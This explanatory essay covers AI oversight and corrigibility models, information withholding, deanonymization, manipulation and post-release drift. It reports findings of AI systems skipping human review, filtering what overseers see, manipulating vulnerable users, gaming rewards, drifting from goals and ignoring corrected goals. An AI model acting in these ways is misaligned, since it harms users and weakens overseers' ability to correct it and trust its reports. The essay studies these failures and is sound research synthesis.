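| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

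If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the agent to wait whichever type of code it has. The person refuses the code on either kind of version 1 and allows it on version 2.0. This policy earns 1 on average.

A person who sees the full version number does better by refusing only version 1.0. If the agent still always waited, the average would rise to 7/6. But the person's new rule works well only for code B, which has the larger stakes. For code A, it blocks the +1 and lets the −2 through, so the agent can raise the average to 8/6 by running code A without asking. The better-informed person gets a higher average, but the agent now asks only about code B.

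Taking information away from the agent can have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, because acting alone is usually right when the other two cases are taken together.

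Limited communication can also reduce deference. The table below adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. It raises one payoff slightly because an agent that always waits can do equally well under the original payoffs. The agent knows which of three codes it has, and the person knows which of four systems is running.

| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
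| System 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| System 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| System 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

An agent that cannot send messages always waits, and the person allows the code only on system 4, for an average of 2.5 points. If the agent can first send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the person whether it has X or Y, and it runs Z without asking. The average rises to about 3.3. A mistake with X or Y loses 10 points, compared with only 1 for Z, so the messages are more useful for X and Y. With three messages, the agent can name every code, so it always waits again, and the average rises to about 3.5.

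In all these examples, the agent that defers less gets the person a higher payoff. The loss of deference matters only if the payoffs leave out something the person cares about. Garber and colleagues think this is likely, because payoff functions cannot express every human preference, but they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Extra information has the same effects when the person ignores what a request implies. It can then even lower the shared payoff, which gives the agent a reason to keep the person less informed.

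### A robot that knows the shelf will give way

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) works through a case similar to the warehouse drone's. A mobile robot proposes to quickly grasp an item on a top shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the operator on the floor cannot see.

If the bracket is faulty, the grasp has a 70% chance of toppling the stack, which loses 1,000 points, and the robot has a 20% chance of dropping the item, which loses 700. The remaining outcome scores 0, so a hazardous grasp averages −840 points. If the shelf is sound, the robot has an 80% chance of a fast retrieval, which scores 500, and a 15% chance of a slightly misaligned one, which scores 200, so the average is 430.

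The operator initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points from the grasp. Since this is positive, the operator would let the grasp go ahead even if the robot asked for a review. Asking loses 100 points, so a robot that predicts this answer grasps without asking and topples the stack.

The same calculation gives the operator's threshold. If q is the probability of a hazard, the grasp is worth 430 − 1,270q on average, which is negative when q is greater than 430/1,270, or about 0.34. At 30%, the operator is just under the threshold.

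Suppose the robot and operator have instead agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and an operator who minds toppled stacks stops the grasp. The other kind of operator in Tong's model would want even the hazardous grasp to go ahead. The robot doesn't know which kind it is working with, but assigns probability b to the operator minding toppled stacks. Once the robot has found a hazard, asking gains 840b − 100 on average, which is positive when b is greater than about 0.12.

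In the example b is 0.5, so a warning is worth 320 points when there is a hazard. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the agreement is worth 96 points per proposed grasp. The threshold of 0.12 does not depend on how common hazards are, because the robot loses points for a request only after finding a hazard. When b is above 0.12 and q is at or below 0.34, the robot and operator can avoid all the harm by agreeing on what a request means.

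### What changes over repeated grasps

The operator can also learn from accidents if the same fault persists. In Tong's example, 90% of hazardous grasps end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, neither of which ever happens on a sound shelf. The operator would therefore recognise the fault after 1.1 grasps on average, but the accident that revealed it would usually be serious.

The operator takes longer to learn when to step in if the evidence is weaker. If the only clue is a wobble that occurs in 60% of hazardous grasps and 40% of safe ones, each wobble multiplies the odds of a hazard by 1.5, and each smooth grasp divides them by 1.5. Starting from 30%, the operator's estimate passes 34% once wobbles outnumber smooth grasps by one, which takes five hazardous grasps on average. Tong proves that the expected wait is at least L/η, where L is the distance to the threshold in log-odds and η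 is the average amount of evidence per grasp. An agent whose failures look much like its successes can therefore cause harm for a long time before anyone learns to step in.

A robot can shorten this by asking, even though the operator will ignore the first request. Tong considers an operator who decides about each grasp before seeing whether the robot has asked, but who takes the request into account next time. The robot loses 100 points now, the first grasp goes wrong anyway, and the operator stops the later ones. This is better than never asking when b is greater than 0.12/γ, where the discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one round later. With γ at 0.9, the threshold rises only to 0.13. Tong has not worked out the best policy for the repeated game or compared asking with learning from accidents.

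Tong takes the choice between acting and asking from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). At each step of the game, the agent acts or asks while the person chooses to trust or to oversee, and the person cannot override an agent that acts. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person does not lose. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, which makes the result true by definition.

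Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model to play the agent and the person in simulated office and household tasks. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones. The researchers had marked the risky situations in advance to compute the reward. Models can evidently learn when to ask if the reward is based on dangers people have already identified, but Tong's robot has to report a danger that nobody else has identified.

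### If the agent wants something else

These models assume that the agent shares the person's goals. A robot rewarded in training only for delivering items would gain nothing from warning the operator. In Tong's example, a hazardous grasp still succeeds 10% of the time, and the robot would lose that chance if its warning led the operator to stop the grasp.

Small differences between the agent's goal and the person's can also add up over a long task. Overman and Bayati consider the case where the agent's and the person's rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most κ at any step. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, their bound allows the person to lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When κ is 1 point and γ is 0.99, the bound is 400 points. This is a worst case, but it means that a nearly shared goal guarantees little when the task is long.

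An agent can also try to do what a person wants but be wrong about what that is. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences and then does what it thinks the person would like best. If its model of the person is correct, it serves them at least as well as an agent that obeys every order. The best agent obeys every order only if the person always gives the best one. As the agent learns the person's preferences, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only those that match what it would have done anyway.

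The argument for letting an agent disobey fails when the agent's model of human preferences leaves out something that matters. Suppose the drone can take a 2-minute route with 6 units of collision risk, a 4-minute route with 4 units, or a 6-minute route with 2 units. An inspector orders the 4-minute route because it avoids a room where people are working. If the drone's model contains only time and risk, it will treat the order as a mistake, however often the inspector repeats it, because no weighting of time and risk makes that route better than both of the others.

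Milli and colleagues found in simulations that agents obeyed too little when their models lacked relevant features, and obeyed more when their models included irrelevant ones. They recommend giving agents a model with too many features rather than too few. They also propose a way to detect an inadequate model when an agent uses one standard method of estimating preferences. With an adequate model, such an agent should follow nearly every first order it receives, so if it rejects first orders, it is probably missing something and should become more obedient.

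In 2018, Ryan Carey raised the same kind of objection to the off-switch result, constructing cases in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of possible rewards removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can verify, because otherwise the agent's entire model of human values has to be right.

### Fully updated deference

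Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objects that uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer only while the person can still teach it something. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it will act on its best estimate and treat a person who reaches for the off switch as an obstacle.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about the objective. An agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

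In the aisle example, a small advantage in accuracy is enough to make the drone stop asking. If the inspector is wrong 5% of the time, waiting is worth 5.5 points. If the drone could read years of delivery records and messages and then judge correctly 97% of the time, deciding for itself would be worth 5.7 points, so it would stop asking. Garber and colleagues' result about redundant observations leads to the same conclusion, since an agent that knows everything the person knows gains nothing by waiting.

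If the agent's model can represent what people want, it may be harmless for the agent to obey less as it learns, because it would be overruling real mistakes. If the model lacks something, as in the example of the three routes, more evidence only makes the agent more confident in the best wrong answer it can represent. It would then treat a justified shutdown command as a human error. Neither the agent nor the person can easily tell whether the model lacks something. A richer model makes this less likely, but it does not give the agent a lasting reason to defer, because even an agent with a perfect model obeys less as it learns.

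### Making deference a fixed priority

Designers could instead make the agent defer to people regardless of what it has learned. In 2015, Nate Soares and others set out five criteria for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction. It should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and not try to get the button pressed. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and the agent should otherwise pursue its task normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the method Soares and others studied could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

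*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five separate scores, in order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weight on deference is so large that no combination of the lower scores can outweigh it. For example, suppose the task is the only other score and ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 points. Waiting adds the deference weight to the agent's total and acting alone subtracts it, so any weight above 1,000 ensures that the agent waits. The full condition also accounts for the other three scores.

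Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits in a one-round game, whatever each side can observe. This removes the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found, because the agent no longer compares the value of waiting with the value of acting. It also removes the gains from making that comparison, so in the File Deletion game the agent earns 1 instead of 7/4, a loss of 43%.

Waiting for approval also protects people only as well as they can judge the proposed action. Nayebi proves that the arrangement benefits people on average if they stop every action that looks harmful given their information. Tong's operator meets this condition and still approves the hazardous grasp, because the grasp looks worth 49 points. The truth score doesn't help by itself, because it penalises false statements and the robot can avoid making any by saying nothing. Only the task score, which has the lowest priority,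 gives the robot a reason to mention the bracket.

The guarantee is also weak for agents that plan ahead. In Nayebi's theorem for many rounds, each safety margin has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. The smallest margin is less than a quarter of that sum, so the theorem can apply only if γ is below 1/9. This excludes almost any agent that can carry out a long task.

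Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. That seems too optimistic for truthfulness, since even correct feedback does not guarantee honesty. Even an agent that meets all five criteria may be less corrigible than its designers want. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) builds such agents and describes a case where this happens.

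### Rules for a warehouse

A company can use these models to decide which choices to leave to its drone. The decision depends on how often a person's answer would change the outcome and how much loss each change would prevent. Suppose the delay from asking a question is a loss of 1 point and wrongly closing an aisle is a loss of 10. Asking is then worthwhile if inspectors correctly keep the aisle open more than 10% of the time. The company should work this out separately for each kind of observation, since the drone may need to ask about deliveries but not about dust on its lens.

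The models also support agreeing in advance on what a request means. Operators learn to approve everything if the robot asks about everything. In Tong's example, suppose the robot asks about every hazardous grasp and a fraction r of safe ones, and that operators who mind accidents stop every grasp it asks about. Each false alarm loses 100 points for the request and, half the time, the 430 points from a good grasp. This reduces the value of the agreement from 96 points to 96 − 220.5r, which is about 52 points when r is 20% and zero when r is about 44%. The company should inspect some of the shelves the robot asked about and record how many were sound. Operators also need to be able to stop the grasp when the request arrives, because the first stack will fall if the warning takes effect one grasp later.

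There is a good case for treating the decision to obey a stop command differently from the decision to ask a question. If the drone weighs costs to decide whether to ask about an aisle and gets it wrong, the company loses some time. If it also weighs costs before obeying a stop command, any gap in its model of human preferences can lead it to ignore the person who noticed the gap. A company could let the drone weigh costs for routine choices but require it to obey stop commands and to wait before doing anything irreversible. None of the theorems covers this combination, but the combination limits the loss of value to cases where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

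Under these models, the company can't use the number of requests as a measure of safety. A drone may ask less because it has learned which questions are pointless, because its model is missing something, or because it no longer gains from being corrected. The company also can't assume that giving inspectors more data, or the drone fewer sensors, will make the drone defer more. Either change can improve or worsen deference, so the company has to test it.

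One test is to plant faults that only the robot can detect, such as a weakened bracket under an empty shelf, and record whether it asks and whether it names the fault. Another is to order it to stop when its evidence strongly favours carrying on. An agent that obeys only when it agrees will pass ordinary shutdown drills but fail this test. If the robot obeys all 60 of 60 such orders, its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 5%. The orders have to come at unpredictable times during real work.

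## What an agent may withhold from people and infer about them

When the warehouse drone asks an inspector whether to close an aisle, it also has to choose what to show them. One flight can produce millions of laser points, but the inspector only has time to read a page or two. The drone therefore leaves out nearly everything it measured, even if its goals match the company's exactly. It also measures things nobody asked about, such as how each employee walks.

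*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an agent that shares a person's goals would ever withhold information from them. In an assistance game, a person and an agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, and the agent has to learn this from the person's actions. Emmons and colleagues add partial observability to this game.

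### When an action interferes with what a person sees

Signal P is more informative than signal Q if someone who doesn't know the state could produce Q from P but not P from Q. For example, a full log is more informative than a copy with the error messages deleted, because nobody can restore the messages from the copy alone. The conversion may involve chance, so an exact temperature is more informative than the same temperature with random noise added.

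An agent's action interferes with observations if another available action would have changed the world in the same way and earned the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal. Skipping a measurement that would drain a drone's battery is not interference, because taking the measurement would have had a different effect on the world.

An agent that shares a person's goals often does best by being open with them. Suppose an agent installs software with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the agent switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average rises to 0.5. The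 best agent therefore reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can lead to deceptive inflation. Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent without private information never needs an interfering action to get the best result.

### Why a well-meaning agent might interfere

An agent that does have private information may interfere because it has no other way to pass that information on. Suppose a computer lists six versions of CUDA that a person could install, and only two work with the person's other software. The agent knows which two, but all it can do is remove entries from the list. A person who picks at random from the full list has a one in three chance of getting a version that works, but if the agent removes the four incompatible versions, any choice will work.

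A person who knows the agent's rule for removing entries learns from the short list which versions work, which the full list would not have shown. The removal looks like a loss of information only when the action is considered alone. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and by that definition this agent does not interfere. They prove that in every assistance game, at least one of the best pairs of policies involves no interference in this sense. The agent also never needs an interfering action if it can send the person everything it has observed and doing so takes no time or effort. Real messages take time to read, however, and people may not understand them.

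An agent may also distort what a person sees to find out what they want. Suppose a person chooses between two computers, one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor, and getting the preferred brand is worth 1 point. Later the agent has to choose for the person between an ordinary computer and one built around graphics chips, and a correct choice is worth 10. If the agent shows the first two computers as they are, the person earns 1 point and the agent has to guess later, which earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it falsely displays one of them as a graphics computer, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer. The person then gets the preferred brand only half the time, but the agent chooses correctly later, for an average total of 10.5.

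The agent no longer has this reason to interfere if the person plays optimally, for example by choosing the left-hand computer to signal a preference for graphics chips. But the two would have to agree on a code, and the person would have to ignore the brands. Letting the person tell the agent their preference is more practical. Emmons and colleagues prove that with free communication in both directions, the pair can get the best result without any interference, even if the person takes everything at face value. Messages from the agent alone are not enough, because the agent lacks information that the person has.

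Finally, an agent may simplify a choice for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary only identifies the better setting, so a person who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. The person follows the choice rule that RLHF assumes, with β equal to 1, and so makes more mistakes when the two values are close. With the manual, they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and 0.1% of the time when it is 7, and they average 3.86 points. With the summary, they pick the wrong setting 1.8% of the time in both cases and average 3.93 points.

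The gain is small and depends on the person. If β is 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 points and the summary 3.52, because the person makes far more mistakes in the cases worth 7. An agent that misjudges how someone makes mistakes can therefore leave out details that would have helped them.

### More private information, more reason to filter

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, the agent sees the second for some of them, and the agent can hide products. Hiding a product with 0.9 and 0.1 helps if the person then chooses one with 0.6 and 0.8, since the value rises from 1.0 to 1.4. But because the agent doesn't see the first numbers, it could also hide a product with 0.9 and 0.4 and leave the person with one that has 0.2 and 0.5, which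 lowers the value from 1.3 to 0.7.

When the agent had no private observations, each additional hidden product lowered the average payoff. The agent gained more from hiding products when it alone saw more of the numbers, but only up to a limit, because each hidden product also removed something the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five products, effectively making the choice itself. These results come from one small game with a simulated person, but they suggest that better sensors will give even a well-meaning agent more reason to filter what people see.

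### Why this is not yet deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling interference "deception" because a person who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities, even though interference leaves them less certain. An inspector who knows that the drone omits every mark with less than a 1% chance of being a crack can infer that the risk is below 1% wherever a mark is missing.

The argument fails when the person doesn't know the policy. Someone who takes the short CUDA list as complete will wrongly believe that the other four versions are unavailable. If the person believes the false display, they will think a graphics computer exists when it doesn't, and most people would call that deception even though it serves the person's interests. An overseer also can't tell from a short list whether the agent removed bad options or inconvenient ones.

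Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. An overseer could also require access to the raw data behind every summary, and ask the agent to mark unsuitable options instead of deleting them. People can check a random sample of the raw data, since nobody will read all of it. If the drone left 288 marks out of a report and 9 of them belonged in it, an inspector who looked at 80 of the omitted marks at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 9. The main drawbacks are the time inspectors spend and the loss of privacy for everyone recorded in the raw data.

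### What ordinary traces reveal

People often reveal more in their writing than they mean to. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), language models inferred attributes such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. They were 240 times as fast as human investigators, at about a hundredth of the cost. Neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training gave effective protection.

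More recent systems can identify the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and pseudonymous material from users of the technology forum Hacker News and from people interviewed by an AI system. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. The researchers also built a system to match people across two databases. It extracts identifying details from a text, searches for similar profiles, and reasons about the best candidates to reject false matches.

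A few harmless details can be enough to identify someone. If three independent details each fit one person in ten, together they narrow a staff of 1,000 to about one person. In the warehouse, these could be a shift pattern, a preferred entrance and a walking pace, all of which the drone records while it looks for cracks. A visitor who crosses the floor has never used the drone or agreed to anything, and cannot find out what it inferred.

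### Agents that treat suggestible users differently

An agent that can tell people apart can also learn which of them to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly.

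Ordinary checks can easily miss this. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of the 2%. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. When they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant in a travel-booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. A better check is to send the same request from two users who differ only in background and compare the replies.

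Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested the obvious remedy of hiding users' traits and wishes from the agent. They trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They evaluated it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

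Each increase of 10 percentage points in these users' share of the training mix made the model 3 to 4 points more likely to tell people at fault that they were not in the wrong. It distinguished people at fault from others as well as before, but approved of both more readily. Asking for honesty barely helped, since approval rose by 11 points for people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 for those who didn't. When the model could see during training what users wanted, it approved of at least 96% of those who wanted reassurance, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people who had other goals.

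Hiding users' wishes therefore spread the flattery to everyone instead of removing it. A model trained without the reassurance-seeking users stayed close to its original behaviour, so developers would do better to change which reactions they reward. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied one model with 7 billion parameters, and both they and Williams and colleagues used simulated users.

Targeting can also come from an instruction. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a business goal that customers could not see. In one case, a customer who was short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models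 promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The fifteenth model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

Such advice can change what people choose. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of people picking the worse option five to eight times higher. Participants still rated these advisers helpful. It is less clear that detailed personal knowledge adds much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that personalising messages made them about 3 percentage points more persuasive in some studies and had little or no effect in others.

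### Rules about what an agent may sense

One way to limit these inferences is to restrict what reaches the agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes policy-gated observation, in which rules determine the channels an agent may use before it perceives anything. If W is the set of all its channels and φ(w) is 1 when the current policy permits channel w, the agent can observe only through

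W_allowed = {w ∈ W : φ(w) = 1}.

In Ferreira's proposal, the channels carry information about the outside world, the person the agent serves, and the agent itself. A consent gate enforces the rules, and training the agent does not weaken the gate because it is not learned. Ferreira also requires the agent to treat its estimate of a person's inner condition as uncertain, because the same trace can fit several conditions. For example, slow typing may mean that someone is tired or eating lunch. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

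Its main weakness is that one channel can support many inferences. The laser that measures beams also records how people walk, but the inspections can't continue without it. The rules also need to cover bystanders. If the drone serves the warehouse manager, Ferreira's scheme treats the staff as part of the outside world, so the gate protects them only if someone writes a rule for them.

The company could instead have a fixed program delete every laser point less than 2.5 metres above the floor before the drone receives the data. This would keep most of the information about the roof and remove most of the information about the staff. But the drone could no longer tell whether anyone was standing under a sagging beam, so it would have to close the aisle every time. If people were there in 10 of 40 cases, the other 30 closures could have waited. The program could avoid closing the aisle early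 in those cases by also reporting whether the aisle is occupied, but nothing about who is there.

Deleting data also conflicts with giving overseers raw data, because nobody can later check what the program removed. The company can reduce this conflict by keeping all the roof data and testing the program separately, with volunteers standing in known places.

### The European ban on inferring emotions

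The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, this ban took effect in February 2025, along with bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban on inferring emotions covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A company may not use a worker's voice to judge whether they are angry, but this ban does not stop it from using their written messages. This gap is large because language models can infer so much from text. The ban covers job interviews, but it is unclear whether it covers inferences about mood.

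Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions under the ban on emotion recognition, so an employer may use a system that warns a tired driver. The ban also does not protect customers. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives the example of a call centre that uses voice recognition to track callers' emotions.

The EU AI Act classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, which subjects it to additional rules. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* describes a deal to delay those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU Council gave the changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Data protection law applies in the meantime. In a 2022 case, Hungary's data protection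 authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings.

The ban also prevents some helpful uses, since the medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. Suppose 10 of 200 employees are close to burnout, and a system that monitors employees' voices flags 7 of them along with 38 others. Under the ban, the 7 lose a chance of early help, and the 38 avoid a false label in their employer's files. If such systems were more accurate, the ban would prevent more benefit relative to the harm it avoids, but the Future of Privacy Forum gives another reason for it, which is that workers and students have little power to object.

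### Limits on how an agent uses what it knows

Stopping an agent from learning about its users would also make it less useful to them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each person wants. It concedes that such a model would learn which arguments each user finds hardest to resist, and could gradually change people's preferences while appearing to serve them.

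A company could therefore let its assistant know about a customer's money trouble but forbid it from using that knowledge to promote the company's interests. The assistant could still point out that a refund would give the customer cash. Since the same fact can support good advice or a sales pitch, the company has to test how the assistant uses it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by pairing each customer who disclosed a vulnerability with one who stated the opposite, and comparing the assistant's replies with and without the business goal.

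For example, suppose the goal raises the share of replies that use a customer's financial situation as pressure from 3% to 25% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 12% for those who aren't. The increase is 22 points for the first group and 10 for the second, a difference of 12 points. Across the nine open models in the study, the actual difference was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about a subject slightly less than those who said they knew it well.

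Regulators and customers usually cannot run this test, because they see only the conversation. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that classified replies with 79% accuracy on a test set in which half the replies were exploitative. If a detector were equally accurate on both kinds of reply and only 5% of real replies were exploitative, about one in six of the replies it flagged would be exploitative. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. A regulator could use such a detector to choose which companies to investigate, but would need to see the assistant's instructions before blaming a company for what its assistant said.

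## Keeping an agent responsive as its experience grows

When a company tests how its agent treats people, the results can go out of date if the agent keeps learning after release. After ten thousand flights, the warehouse drone's behaviour depends on a history that no inspector has reviewed.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a stream of experience that lasts for years. They expect the ability to adapt to make these agents safer in some ways. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, expects the opposite, arguing that a lifetime of learning could erase an agent's "factory settings" for good behaviour. Neither work includes measurements, but other researchers have now measured how agents change.

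Training an agent after release changes its weights, the numbers in the model that determine how it responds, and nobody can read these changes directly. An agent with fixed weights can still change by writing notes to a memory store, and people can read those notes if they have the time. An agent can also work on one task for so long that its instructions are far back in its context, the text the model reads each time it acts. Weights and memories carry over to the next task, but the context does not.

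### Weights that change after release

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that harmless training can weaken an agent's safety behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two models with 7 billion parameters invent coding problems and learn from solving them. Every 10 training steps, they tested how the models responded to harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell gradually over 200 steps, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a similar model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

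Some commercial agents already learn from use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that the company Cursor retrains on its users' reactions and can replace as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the retrained agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

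The agent also exploited two faults in the reward during training. The developers had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward penalised bad code but not missing code. The developers found and corrected both faults.

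### Memories that change

A single memory can change an agent much faster than training does. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten requests every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the change well, but the cause is fairly clear.

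Memories of ordinary work can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, a coding agent summarised what it had learned from three rounds of software tasks. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4% without them.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants that handled thousands of routine messages, with no attacker involved. After every 200 messages, they froze a copy of the assistant's memory and gave the assistant the same 40 requests, both with and without that memory. They counted a violation, such as revealing one patient's details to another, as caused by memory only if the unsafe content came from the memory and the assistant behaved safely without it.

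Violations generally became more common as memory grew. On the simulated office records, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers included requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

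More experience can make an agent both more capable and less safe. In the stress tests of *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned from experience completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents. They also had safety failures in 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435), compared with 24% (833) for unchanged agents. A company that tracked only completed tasks would miss the increase in safety failures.

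### Very long tasks

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured it in a simulated investment fund (*Technical Report*, 2025). They gave an agent a goal, such as keeping the emissions of the fund's companies low, then sent it news and emails that favoured profit. The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80% of its budget into companies that fit the goal and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

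When the assigned goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift significantly, but it was not enough when the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents drifted more through inaction than through action. Some bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. An overseer who reviews only new actions would miss this.

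To test whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower in most cases, so they suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

Newer models do better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many continued in the same direction, which shows that an agent can pick up faults from another agent's records.

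Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, much as an overseer does when correcting an agent. Most models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

Agents now run for far longer than these tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work for days or weeks. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their environment, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access to the model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its pre-release tests had missed. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped keep them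 aligned for longer.

### Does experience make agents safer?

Silver and Sutton argue that an experienced agent could notice when its behaviour worries people and change it. The fall in dissatisfied replies at Cursor supports this. But the refund agent also adapted to people's reactions, and it made customers happy at the company's expense. People can also object only to what they notice, as with the fitness coach.

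They also expect an experienced agent to work around malfunctioning hardware, which a fixed system might not detect. This would be useful if the drone's camera failed in flight. However, the agent may also try to work around safety limits, so it has to be able to tell them apart from hardware faults.

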